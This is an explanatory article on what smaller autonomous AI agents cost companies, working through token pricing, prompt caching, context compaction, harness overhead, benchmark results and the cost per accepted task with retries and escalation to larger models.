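# The cost and control of smaller autonomous AI agents in companies

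## What are smaller autonomous agents?

An AI agent is a language model working in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a web page or running a command, and ordinary software carries it out. The model then reads the result and chooses another action, until it stops or something stops it. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new question after each answer, an agent can keep working for minutes or hours without anyone typing. This makes it usable for jobs like repairing software, updating customer records or assembling a financial report.

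Smaller autonomous agents run on cheaper models, below the top of a developer's range. Until recently, these models tended to stop early or go off track on long tasks. By 2026, the better ones could finish many such tasks at a fraction of the top models' price per unit of text.

### One run, step by step

FrontierCode, a set of 150 programming tasks from the company Cognition, gives a realistic example of the work an agent receives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on its model Claude Sonnet 5, describes the set-up, in which the agent gets a copy of a real software project and a description of one problem in it, then works without human help. One task concerns faults in how aiohttp, a Python framework, handles websockets (connections that stay open between a browser and a server). A run on such a task might go as follows.

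Suppose an agent is told to fix a software fault. A program called the harness builds the text that the model receives, executes the model's requests and decides when to stop. The text the model receives on one pass is called the context. At first it consists of standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the problem report. Model makers bill for this text by the token, which is often a word or part of one. Simon Willison (2026), in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, counted about 56,000 tokens in a Python file of 4,279 lines. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, giving Claude Sonnet 5.5 a command line and a text editor adds 1,585 tokens to the context.

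Each pass of the loop is a turn. On the first turn, the model writes a short plan (find the code that closes connections, reproduce the fault, repair it, test) and ends with a tool call. A tool call is text in an agreed format, here a request to search the project for a function's name. The model can't run anything itself, so the harness does the search and adds the list of matching files to the context.

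On the second turn, the model receives everything from the first turn plus that list, and outputs a request to open one of the files. On the third, it writes a small test that triggers the fault and has the harness run it. The test fails, as expected. The model then edits the code and reruns the test, which passes, but the project's full set of tests now shows a failure elsewhere, and the model spends several more turns on that. The context grows with each turn because it includes the history of the earlier ones, although makers charge less for the part they have already processed (prompt caching).

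In most harnesses, the run ends when the model replies without calling a tool. It can also end at a set limit, such as the 100 actions per task allowed in OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer. The model's closing message can't establish whether the repair is good. FrontierCode grades work mainly with tests hidden from the agent.

Agents that do office work run the same loop with different tools. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, puts an agent inside a simulated company with 47 applications and gives it a single instruction in plain English. The agent has to find the right functions, make dozens of calls that depend on one another, follow the company's written policies and ignore planted distractions. It passes or fails based on results, such as whether the right customer records changed.

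An agent can also start other agents, called subagents, and give each a part of the task. On many models, the user can choose an effort level, which controls how much the model reasons and acts before it finishes. This setting affects cost a good deal. In *Claude Sonnet 5.5*, Willison (2026) asked that model for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. At the "xhigh" level, the drawing cost 5.74 cents. At "max", the model reasoned for 128,000 tokens, reached its token limit and produced no drawing, at a cost of $1.28.

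### What "smaller" means

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep that number secret for their main commercial models, so outsiders have to judge size by price. In June 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in "three model sizes", each with its own price (quoted in Willison, 2026). Per million tokens, Sol cost $5 for input (what the model reads) and $30 for output (what it writes), Terra cost $2.50 and $15, and Luna cost $1 and $6.

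Price is a loose guide to size, though. About a month later, OpenAI cut the price of the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20. OpenAI credited engineering work that had lowered its serving costs by 20% (Willison, 2026). That saving doesn't explain the whole cut, and competition among cheap models probably explains some of the rest. So for a closed model, "smaller" means "in a cheaper tier", and a price cut can move a model to another tier.

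Makers of open models publish the parameters for anyone to download. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (Sharma and Mehta, 2025) classifies models as small if they have roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters, occasionally 20 billion. Microsoft's Phi-4-Mini has 3.8 billion. A model with 12 billion parameters fits on a server with a single graphics processor, so a company can run it on its own machines and pay for hardware and electricity instead of tokens.

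A model of that size and a mid-tier commercial model suit different jobs. Sharma and Mehta recommend small open models for narrow, repetitive steps, such as pulling fields out of a document, picking a tool and filling in its arguments, or producing output in a fixed format. They suggest first training the model further on 10,000 to 50,000 recorded examples of successful agent work. They would still use a larger model for complicated repairs across a big software project, synthesis of long material, and safety-critical judgments. Their measure of success is lenient, since it counts a task as successful when the output has a valid format and the tool call runs without error, regardless of how good the answer is.

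Vendors sell mid-tier commercial models to handle entire tasks, from instruction to result. These models can also have much longer context windows. Claude Sonnet 5 accepts 1 million tokens, while most models in the survey accept around 128,000 or fewer. The survey covers models up to late 2025, and small open models have improved since, so its rankings are dated, but the division of labor it describes is still a useful starting point.

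### Claude Sonnet 5

Anthropic's model lines, from cheapest to most expensive, are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable. Claude Sonnet 5 came out on June 30, 2026. Worry about AI bills was pushing some companies toward cheaper Chinese models at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work*. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that Sonnet 5 could make plans, use browsers and terminals, and work autonomously at a level that had required larger, more expensive models a few months earlier. Early testers told the company that the model finished complex tasks where earlier Sonnet models stopped short, and that it checked its own output without being asked.

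Testimonials picked by the seller are weak evidence. The following table shows the model's scores from the system card beside those of the previous Sonnet and Opus 4.8, the more expensive model that Anthropic chose for comparison.

| Test | Task | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | Real coding tasks | 49% | 61.2% | 63.8% |
| ProgramBench | Rebuilding a program without its source code | 52–74% | 76–86% | 80–90% |
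| Toolathlon | Office, shopping, data and research tasks with 604 tools | 49.4% | 54.3% | 59.9% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional documents, rated by paired comparison | 1395 | 1618 | 1615 |

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, measured the results in the first row, and the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis measured those in the last. Anthropic ran the other two tests itself. Sonnet 5 comes close to Opus 4.8 or ties with it on coding and professional documents, and it scores about halfway between its predecessor and Opus on Toolathlon. The gap is wide in competition mathematics, where Sonnet 5 scored 79.5% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad and Opus 4.8 scored 96.7%.

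For unattended work, consistency matters more than the headline scores in the system card. Anthropic ran every Toolathlon task three times, and Sonnet 5 got all three attempts right on 40.7% of tasks, compared with 48.1% for Opus 4.8 and 38.0% for Sonnet 4.6. By this stricter measure, Sonnet 5 is only slightly better than Sonnet 4.6.

The other is how many turns the model takes to finish a task. Sonnet 5 averaged 26 turns per Toolathlon task, while Sonnet 4.6 averaged 16.5. On AA-Briefcase, a test built from multi-week office projects, Sonnet 5 tied statistically with Opus 4.8 but averaged 183 turns, compared with 55 for Opus. "Close to Opus at a lower price" therefore refers to the price per token, and a finished task may not cost less.

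Nearly right is also common. The Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal AI company Harvey, checks each piece of legal work against a list of expert criteria, typically more than 50. Sonnet 5 met 88% of the criteria on average and met all of them in just 8.9% of tasks. A partner at a law firm would find most of that work useful and would have to read all of it. (On behavior, Anthropic's audit placed Sonnet 5 ahead of Sonnet 4.6 and somewhat behind Opus 4.8.)

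### What it costs

Sonnet 5 launched at an introductory price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The price was due to rise to $3 and $15 on September 1, but on August 10 Anthropic made the introductory price permanent. Opus 4.8 cost $5 and $25 in the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Pricing*, so a Sonnet 5 token costs 40% as much.

Sonnet 5 is harder to compare with the older Sonnet 4.6, priced at $3 and $15, because the two models divide text into tokens differently. According to Anthropic's documentation, models from Claude 4.7 onward use a new tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, which produces about 30% more tokens from the same text. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 both use it, so the 40% figure stands, but Sonnet 4.6 does not. Text that cost $3.00 to feed into Sonnet 4.6 costs about $2.60 on Sonnet 5, a saving of 13% rather than the 33% difference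 in list price. The increase in tokens depends on the material. Willison measured 42% more for an English document, 27% more for Python code and almost no change for Chinese, so an office working in English saves about 5%.

If the price had risen to $3 as planned, the same text would have cost 30% more than before. The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* put the real cost at double, based on the $3 price and tests by Artificial Analysis in which Sonnet 5 used far more tokens than its predecessor.

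Sonnet 5 was Anthropic's newest mid-tier model for three months. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) announced its successor on September 28, at the same price per token. The company says Sonnet 5.5 needs far fewer tokens for the same work and costs up to 30% less per task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work in a terminal, it scored 70.6%, compared with 10.3% for Sonnet 5. Anthropic's small model, Haiku 5.5, followed at a tenth of the price of Haiku 4.5, which had cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. OpenAI has also replaced its range, and its newer model for everyday work is GPT-6.2 Sol.

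The table below gives list prices per million tokens. The Claude prices date from November 2026 and Luna's from July. Willison (2026) recorded the price of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's top model, at its launch in November. The last column shows the cost of a one-hour coding session with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, an example from Anthropic's price list.

| Model | Tier | Input | Output | Tokens for the sample session |
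|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | Small | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (longer prompts) | Small | $0.50 | $2.50 | n/a |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Small | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Middle | $2 | $10 | $0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Upper | $4 | $20 | $0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Top | $8 | $40 | $1.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Top | $8 | $40 | $1.00 |

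The last column is calculated with the same number of tokens for every model. The turn counts above show that models actually need different numbers, and a real hour of agent work can use many times more. The column still shows how widely token costs vary. For $100, a company can buy the tokens for 100 sessions of this size on Fable 5.2, 400 on Sonnet 5.5 or about 8,000 on Haiku 5.5. Tokens may not be the main expense with the cheapest models, because Anthropic charges $0.08 an hour to host an agent session, about six times what the Haiku tokens cost.

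A company can't reliably predict how many runs its budget will cover from the average cost of a run, because runs of the same task can use very different numbers of tokens. When Microsoft (2026) gave Sonnet 5 the same cloud-design task several times, one run used 16,000 tokens and another used 6.6 million.

Lower prices let a company afford more runs, but its employees then have more runs to oversee, and an hour of their time costs the same as before. Suppose an employee spends five minutes checking each session's result. The 100 Fable sessions take a little over eight hours to check, or about one working day. The 400 Sonnet sessions take 33 hours, and the 8,000 Haiku sessions take 667 hours, or about 83 working days.

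## Why does a long agent run cost so much?

The sample session in the price table used 50,000 input tokens, but a long agent run can use more than 10 million. Most of those tokens are repeated text, because the harness resends the whole context on every turn. If the agent opens a long file on turn 3, the company pays for that file again on every later turn.

### The arithmetic of one run

Suppose a run lasts T turns. Every turn includes a fixed context of C tokens, mainly instructions and tool descriptions. The history grows by g tokens a turn. On turn number t, the model reads C + g × t tokens. Since 1 + 2 + 3 and so on up to T comes to T(T + 1)/2, the whole run takes

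input tokens = T × C + g × T(T + 1)/2

The first part of the formula grows in proportion to the length of the run. The second part grows roughly with the square of the length, so it makes up most of the total in a long run.

Suppose an agent has a fixed context of 20,000 tokens, adds 2,000 tokens of history each turn, and resends all of it every turn at Claude Sonnet 5.5's price of $2 per million input tokens. The cost per turn rises from about 4 cents on the first turn to 44 cents on the hundredth. A run of 50 turns sends 1 million tokens of fixed context and 2.55 million of history, for a total of 3.55 million tokens, or $7.10. A run of 100 turns sends 12.1 million tokens and costs $24.20, which is 3.4 times as much for twice the turns.

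These quantities are close to what developers' agents use in practice. *TraceLab* (2026) studies recorded sessions in Claude Code and Codex, the coding harnesses of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to a recount in *TokTier* (2026), the recordings cover 4,265 sessions by 43 developers, with 54.9 billion input tokens and 187 million output tokens. The average session had 84 turns and 12.9 million input tokens, almost 300 for each output token.

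### What prompt caching changes

Few companies pay $24.20 for such a run, because model makers discount repeated text. Before a model can write anything, it has to turn each input token into a set of intermediate numbers. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company's servers save these numbers and reuse them when a later request begins with exactly the same text. This works well for agents, since the harness normally adds new text at the end and leaves the earlier text unchanged. But if the instructions open with the current time, then once the time changes, the servers can't reuse the numbers for anything after it.

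For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic charges $2.50 per million tokens to write text into a cache that lasts five minutes, and $0.10 per million to read it back. For OpenAI's newer models, a cache write costs 1.25 times the normal input price and lasts at least 30 minutes. A read costs a tenth or a twentieth of the normal input price, depending on the model.

In the example, the harness writes each token to the cache once and reads it on every later turn. Over 50 turns it writes 120,000 tokens ($0.30) and reads 3.43 million ($0.34), so the input costs $0.64 instead of $7.10. Over 100 turns, the input costs $1.74 instead of $24.20.

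Output tokens add to the cost. The sessions counted in *TokTier* had about 520 output tokens per turn, so the table assumes 500, at $10 per million. The last column extends the same run to 200 turns.

| | 50 turns | 100 turns | 200 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 3.55 million | 12.1 million | 44.2 million |
| Input cost without caching | $7.10 | $24.20 | $88.40 |
| Cache writes | $0.30 | $0.55 | $1.05 |
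| Cache reads | $0.34 | $1.19 | $4.38 |
| Output | $0.25 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Total with caching | $0.89 | $2.24 | $6.43 |
| Cache reads as a share of the total | 38% | 53% | 68% |

Caching cuts the bill by about nine-tenths, but the cost still grows in much the same way as a run gets longer. Going from 50 turns to 100 multiplies it by 2.5. Kumar (2026), in *TurnCost*, found slightly slower growth in 600 published coding runs, where doubling the number of turns multiplied the cost by about 2.3. Kumar also calculated that an estimate that ignores caching is seven times too high when the cache works almost perfectly, four times too high at 90% efficiency and 2.4 times too high at 75%. A company that multiplies its expected tokens by the list price will badly overestimate both what its agents cost and what it could save by trimming them.

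Haiku 5.5's higher prices begin at 100,000 tokens. Cached tokens count toward that limit, so caching doesn't keep a long run below it. The example run crosses the limit on turn 41. On Haiku, the first 40 turns would cost about 5 cents and the other 60 about 63 cents.

Waiting also costs money, because cached text expires. Suppose the agent stops after turn 50 to ask a question and an employee answers half an hour later. By then the five-minute cache has expired, so the harness has to write 120,000 tokens again, which costs 30 cents instead of about 1 cent. The delay adds about a third to the cost of the first 50 turns. Anthropic also sells a one-hour cache, with writes at $4 per million tokens. It would add 33 cents over the 100-turn run, so with a single half-hour wait, it saves money only if the wait comes after about turn 60, when there is more context to write again.

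In the recorded sessions, 96% of the context came from the cache when less than a minute had passed since the previous turn. The share fell to 70% after a gap of 5 to 15 minutes and to 17% after more than an hour. Long gaps came mostly before turns started by a person. *TraceLab* reports that on those turns in Claude Code, only 1.7% of the tokens the servers processed afresh were new material, and the rest was old context that had dropped out of the cache. An agent that works without interruption mostly avoids this expense. When a company makes its agents wait for approval, the delay adds to its token bill as well as its wage bill.

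### Shortening the context

If the harness kept the context at a fixed size, total input would grow only in proportion to the number of turns. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) gives an example of a conversation that grows by 500 tokens a turn for 200 turns. Sending the full history every turn takes about 13 times as many tokens in total as holding the context to 4,000 tokens.

Harnesses approximate this by compaction, which means replacing old history with something shorter, often a summary written by a model. Compaction adds a cost up front and reduces the cost of later turns. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the net saving. The number of tokens removed is multiplied by the number of turns still to come and by the cache-read price. The cost of producing and caching the replacement is then subtracted, along with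 the cost of any extra turns in which the agent looks up what it has lost.

Suppose the harness compacts the example run after turn 50, replacing 100,000 tokens of history with a 10,000-token summary. Producing and caching the summary costs about 14 cents. If 50 turns remain, the shorter context saves 45 cents, for a net gain of 31 cents on a $2.24 run. If 15 or fewer turns remain, compacting loses the company money. Calculating with the uncached price would overstate the saving as $9.

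The gain from compaction is larger with models whose cache discount is smaller. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested models whose uncached input cost five to six times as much as cached input, compared with 20 times for Sonnet 5.5. Its method deletes long tool results without summarizing them, but keeps a short record of each call so that the agent can repeat the call if it needs the result. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Kimi K2.6 cost 40 cents per task with its full context and solved 59%. When the harness compacted the context at 16,000 tokens, the cost fell to 19 cents and the model solved 61%, a difference within the variation between runs.

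An 8,000-token context was too small to hold the work, so the cost per task rose to 25 cents and the success rate fell to 50%. With model-written summaries at the same limit, a task cost 60 cents, 50% more than with no compaction, and the success rate was 43%. In *ReFold* (2026), the calls that produced summaries accounted for 14% of a task's cost and added about two and a half minutes.

Trimming a tool's output before it enters the context avoids these costs, and it saves the most early in a run. On Sonnet 5.5, a 2,000-token result costs 2.3 cents by the end of a 100-turn run if it arrives on turn 10, but only 0.7 cents if it arrives on turn 90. Agents in Park and colleagues' benchmark runs later used only 27% of the tokens their tools returned, but the harness can't identify those tokens in advance. When the researchers removed only what was safe to remove, such as blank space and repeated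 lines, they cut the output by 14% and the cost of coding tasks by about 5%.

Kumar's data suggest that a run's cost depends more on the number of turns than on how much each turn adds. The median tool result in those 600 runs was about 120 to 290 tokens long, depending on the model and harness. The number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in cost between runs (on a logarithmic scale), and the average size of a result accounted for 4%. Part of the 84% is to be expected, because a run's cost is the sum of the costs of its turns. Kumar doesn't claim that a company could remove turns without harming the work.

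Park and colleagues tried to reduce the number of turns. They instructed agents to make several tool calls in one turn when the calls didn't depend on each other. OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna then finished coding tasks in 26 turns instead of 32, but it made 11% more tool calls, some of them pointless, and the cost rose by 2%. An index of the available files cut Luna's cost by 32% on questions about a large collection of documents, because the agent could find a file with one query instead of a chain of searches. When the researchers combined all their techniques, costs fell by 23% on average and accuracy by 3%. Most of the savings came from long runs, and between 17% and 29% of tasks, depending on the model, became more expensive.

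### Where the tokens go

Bai, Huang and colleagues traced the spending in far more runs in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (April 2026). The paper covers eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults with tests that check each repair. Every model attempted every task four times in the same harness, making 16,000 runs.

An average run used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chatbot conversation about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a single question that tests reasoning about code. Most of the extra tokens were input. For one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads were the largest expense at every stage of the work, from the first plan to the final checks, even though an output token cost 50 times as much as a cached one. The cost of cache reads rose steadily as the context grew. Costs jumped when the agent opened a new file, ran the tests or wrote a script.

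Runs that cost more were not much more likely to succeed. The researchers ranked each model's four runs on a task from cheapest to most expensive. The second-cheapest runs succeeded a little more often than the cheapest, and beyond that accuracy leveled off. In the expensive runs, agents were much more likely to view and edit the same files repeatedly. For the least economical models, about half of all file operations were repeats. A company therefore can't treat a large bill as a sign of thorough work. This doesn't prove that the extra spending was useless, because an agent that has started on the wrong approach will both spend more and fail more often.

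The clearest waste was on the 100 tasks that none of the eight models solved. The models generally used more tokens on these than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and about 2 million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues think the models have no reliable way to recognize a task they can't solve, so they keep exploring, retrying and rereading.

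It is also hard to tell in advance which tasks will be expensive. Professional developers' estimates of how long each repair would take a person matched token use only loosely. About 7% of the tasks they expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour. The models were poor at predicting their own token use, too.

Bai and colleagues report that runs of the same task can differ by up to 30 times in tokens, the widest gap in the study. On average across the 500 tasks, a model's most expensive run of a task costs about twice as much as its cheapest. The average gap is much smaller because most sets of four runs vary moderately, while a few include one that goes badly wrong.

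Later work supports the lower figure as the normal case. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran the open model Kimi K3 2,700 times, with 15 repeats of each set-up. About two-thirds of repeats cost between a quarter less and a third more than the typical run. With that much variation, the most expensive of four runs would usually cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest. The number of turns probably explains much of the spread. In *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026), one task took from 7 to 18 turns with the same settings. With the context sizes and cached prices of the Sonnet 5.5 example, 7 turns would cost about 14 cents and 18 turns about 29. So a company that has measured one run can budget double that cost for an ordinary repeat, but this won't cover rare extremes such as Microsoft's cloud-design task,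 where the longest run used about 400 times as many tokens as the shortest.

The eight models that Bai and colleagues studied are now old; the newest are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Park and colleagues' measurements from November 2026 cover newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The stronger models now finish many benchmark tasks in 10 to 15 turns, which keeps the history short. Real sessions are much longer, and the older finding still holds for them. Cache reads made up as much as 73% of the cost in the longest sessions that Park and colleagues examined, and 59.5% of all spending in the *TraceLab* recordings.

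Accumulated history makes up a smaller share of the cost when runs are short and the model reasons at length. In Smékal's results for Kimi K3, output was only 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost. The typical run lasted between 12 and 38 turns, depending on the task, so the history had less time to build up. Two-thirds of the runs also used high or maximum effort, at which the model reasons at length, and makers bill that reasoning as output. Raising the effort from low to maximum increased the average cost of a run from 12 cents to 56 cents, on tasks that the model nearly always solved anyway. For short jobs, a company may therefore save more by lowering the effort level than by trimming the context.

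### Same model, different bill

Two companies can pay very different amounts to run the same model on the same task, partly because they use different harnesses. For *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, engineers at the Belgian research institute imec ran 64 programming tasks on two open models, using the harnesses Claude Code, Codex and Pi. The choice of harness made little difference to the number of tasks solved, which ranged from 28 to 33. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, Codex sent 192 million input tokens and solved 33 tasks, while Claude Code sent 480 million and solved 32. The engineers rented graphics processors by the hour, so a faster run cost less. Codex finished in half the time and cost $22.80, or 69 cents per solved task, compared with $45, or $1.41 per solved task, for Claude Code.

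With the smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, the same two harnesses cost $9 and $10.26. The extra cost therefore depends on the combination of model and harness, so a company has to test the pair it intends to use.

Park and colleagues found a similar gap when they measured cost at token prices. On the same 100 tasks, Claude Code and Codex easily cost twice as much as a bare harness, with little difference in accuracy. Claude Code sends about 12,800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions on every turn, and Codex sends about 11,400. The simplest harness, which has a single command-line tool and no instructions, sends 240.

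This is the fixed context, C in the formula, and it makes up a larger share of the cost of short runs. In the Sonnet 5.5 example, removing all 20,000 tokens of it would save 38% of the cost of a 10-turn run but only 11% of a 100-turn run. Much of this text concerns the user's experience, such as how to display results in a terminal, which an unattended agent has little need for. Other instructions shape how the agent behaves. Park and colleagues measured cost and accuracy, so their results can't show whether an agent acts less carefully without those instructions.

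An update to the harness can also suddenly make a run more expensive. During imec's tests, an update to Claude Code introduced a fault that changed the beginning of the context between turns. The share of input that came from the cache fell from 97% to 30% until a corrected version restored it. At Anthropic's token prices, a drop to 30% would raise the input cost of the 100-turn example from $1.74 to about $21.50. The agent's work would look the same, so a company would notice the increase only if it tracked the cache rate or the bill.

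The way a company organizes its files also affects how much searching agents do. Park and colleagues gave agents the same documents in different arrangements. Agents used 3 to 6 turns per run for searching when the files had descriptive names and sat in one folder, and 7 to 16 when the files had random names and sat in nested folders. Each new session started with no knowledge of the layout, so agents repeated searches from earlier sessions.

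The wording of the task has a smaller effect on average. Smékal took five tasks from SWE-bench Verified and wrote each one in 12 ways, from a full specification of several hundred words to a few lines saying what the user needed. Cutting the full specification to a few lines raised the cost by 30% on average. The increase ranged from 13% to 115% across tasks, and with only five tasks the average is uncertain (90% interval: 5% to 59%). Success rates did not measurably change.

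Removing the concrete examples of correct behavior from the description increased the number of turns by 7%. Removing the list of assumptions or the general success criteria made no measurable difference, so length was not what helped. At low effort, the cheapest description on four of the five tasks was the raw output of the failing test, pasted in with no explanation. An agent that starts with an exact case of the fault presumably spends fewer turns finding one.

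In Smékal's tests, a 30% increase in cost added between 3 and 17 cents to a run. Even 17 cents is only about 10 seconds' pay for an engineer who costs $60 an hour, so writing a careful specification for a single job will not save enough on tokens to cover the engineer's time. If a company reuses an instruction in 10,000 runs, the same increase would add $300 to $1,700, enough to justify spending an hour or two testing different versions.

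## When is a smaller model cheaper per finished task?

When a cheap run fails, the company has paid for the tokens and for finding the failure, and it still has the task to do. A fair comparison of two models therefore takes everything the company spends on each model's attempts and on checking them, and divides it by the number of tasks whose results the company accepts.

### Cost per accepted task

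Suppose a run costs r, checking its result costs k, and a share p of runs succeed. Then

cost per accepted task = (r + k) ÷ p

The formula divides by p to account for retries. A company that repeats a task until an attempt succeeds needs 1/p attempts on average (two, if half of them succeed), and it pays for a run and a check each time. The formula assumes that the company checks every attempt, that the check is always correct, and that attempts are independent, so a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt.

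Amazon released its model Ergo on December 1, 2026. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active at any time, according to *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026). It counts as a smaller model only because of its price, which is $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, compared with $4 and $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. In its launch post, Amazon (2026) compares the two on AI SWE, a set of software tasks from its own businesses that it kept out of Ergo's training data. Ergo solved 65.4% of the tasks on the first attempt and Opus solved 85.3%. Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per task, which Amazon's cloud division says is a tenth of the cost of Opus, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

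If an Opus run costs c and checking a result costs k, an accepted task costs (0.1c + k) ÷ 0.65 on Ergo and (c + k) ÷ 0.85 on Opus, using rounded success rates of 65% and 85%. Ergo is cheaper when k is below about 2.8c. Good automatic tests make checking nearly free, and with free checking an accepted task costs about an eighth as much on Ergo. The gap narrows as checks become more expensive, because an accepted task takes 1.54 checks on average with Ergo and 1.18 with Opus.

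Amazon's figures imply that an Opus run costs about $14. At that price, Ergo and Opus cost the same per finished task when checking each attempt costs about $40, or 40 minutes of review by an engineer who costs $60 an hour. Many code changes take less time than that to review, so Ergo would be cheaper for those changes if these figures hold.

The result depends heavily on the gap in success rates, which varies by type of work. The table below uses other scores from Amazon's post, with the same tenfold cost difference assumed for every test.

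| Test | Ergo | Opus 5.5 | Ergo is cheaper if a check costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public coding tasks) | 74% | 71% | No limit |
| AI SWE (Amazon's software tasks) | 65% | 85% | 2.8c |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a terminal) | 46% | 65% | 2.1c |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's longest tasks) | 21% | 60% | 0.4c |

A cheaper model that succeeds as often as a more expensive one costs less per finished task, regardless of how much it costs to check each result. This can also be true among high-priced models. According to the newsletter item *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, Claude Opus 5 matched the more expensive Fable 5 on many tasks at half the running cost.

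Success rates can also widen a small difference in price. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $1.58 per AI SWE task, 12% more than Ergo, but solved only 58.6% of the tasks. Excluding the cost of checking, each solved task therefore cost 25% more than with Ergo ($2.70 compared with $2.16). The comparison also has to be with a current large model. Opus 4.8, which was in Anthropic's upper tier as recently as June, solved 41% of the AI SWE tasks, so a company still using it for such work would get more successes from Ergo at a lower price per token.

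A tenfold difference in cost may not carry over to other jobs. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien used each model to run an agent with four subagents that turned the same podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary. The Ergo run cost between $0.21 and $0.35, depending on how many tokens it wrote to the cache. The Opus run cost $1.04, or about three to five times as much. With the AI SWE success rates, a fivefold difference would lower the break-even point from 2.8c to 2.4c, and a threefold difference would lower it to 1.8c.

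Bien ran each model only once, but the results also differed in ways a pass rate wouldn't capture. Opus delivered 32 verified links and Ergo 20. Opus asked whether to leave out a personal topic the guest had raised, while Ergo included it without asking. Bien thought these differences justified Opus's higher price for this job. Ergo could save at most 83 cents, which pays for about 50 seconds of the engineer's time in the example above.

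### Why retries fail together

If each attempt had an independent 65% chance of success, a model would solve 88% of tasks within two attempts and 96% within three. Real retries do much worse, because tasks differ in difficulty. A model that lacks some piece of knowledge will still lack it when it retries, and it is likely to misread an ambiguous instruction the same way twice.

Across repeated attempts at Toolathlon, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly succeeded on the same tasks and failed on the same tasks. It scored 54.3%, so if its three attempts at each task had been independent, it would have got all three right on about 16% of tasks. It did so on 40.7%. The same pattern appeared across models in Bai and colleagues' study, where every model failed the same 100 tasks.

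Suppose a model always solves 50 tasks out of 100, has a 50% chance of solving each of another 30, and never solves the last 20. Its average success rate is 65%. After the first round, 35 tasks remain, including the 20 it never solves. A second round solves seven or eight of them, a success rate of 21%, and in a third round the rate falls to 14%. In the second round, the company pays for nearly five attempts for each additional task solved, instead of the 1.5 that the formula predicts. A company deciding whether to allow retries therefore needs to measure how often second attempts succeed, because it can't work this out from the average success rate.

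If each task gets only one attempt, the formula holds without assuming independence, because total spending divided by accepted tasks is still (r + k) ÷ p. But the smaller model leaves more tasks unfinished: on AI SWE, 35 out of 100 for Ergo and 15 for Opus. If an employee has to finish them, the cost of checking doesn't affect the comparison, because both models need one check per task. Ergo saves 0.9c per task on runs, but its 20 extra failures per 100 tasks add an average of 0.2 times the cost of finishing a task by hand. Ergo is therefore cheaper as long as finishing a failed task costs less than 4.5c, or about $63. That pays for roughly an hour of the engineer's time, and some repairs take much longer.

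### Trying the smaller model first

Instead of repeating a failed task on the same model or giving it to a person, a company can pass it to a larger model. This is called escalation. In the Ergo example, every task costs one Ergo run and one check, and the 35% that fail also cost an Opus run and a second check:

0.1c + k + 0.35 × (c + k) = 0.45c + 1.35k

Sending everything straight to Opus costs c + k, so escalation is cheaper if a check costs less than about 1.6c, or $22 in this example.

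The comparison assumes that Opus can solve every task that Ergo solves, which is the least favorable case for escalation. Both approaches then finish 85 of 100 tasks, and Opus solves 20 of the 35 that Ergo failed. If Ergo can solve some tasks that Opus can't, escalation finishes more than 85 for the same money, provided that Ergo's failed attempts don't mislead Opus. A company can prevent this by giving Opus the original task and a clean copy of the files.

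The table below shows the cost per accepted task with an Opus run at $14 and an engineer's time at $60 an hour.

| Time to check one attempt | Ergo with independent retries | Ergo first, then Opus | Opus only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $9.85 | $15.35 | $22.35 |
| 15 minutes | $25.23 | $31.24 | $34.12 |
| 30 minutes | $48.31 | $55.06 | $51.76 |
| 45 minutes | $71.38 | $78.88 | $69.41 |

The Ergo-only figures are too low because they are based on the assumption that retries succeed as often as first attempts. Of the other two options, escalation is 31% cheaper when a check takes 5 minutes and 8% cheaper when it takes 15. When a check takes more than about 22 minutes, escalation costs more, because the company pays an engineer to read work that it then throws away.

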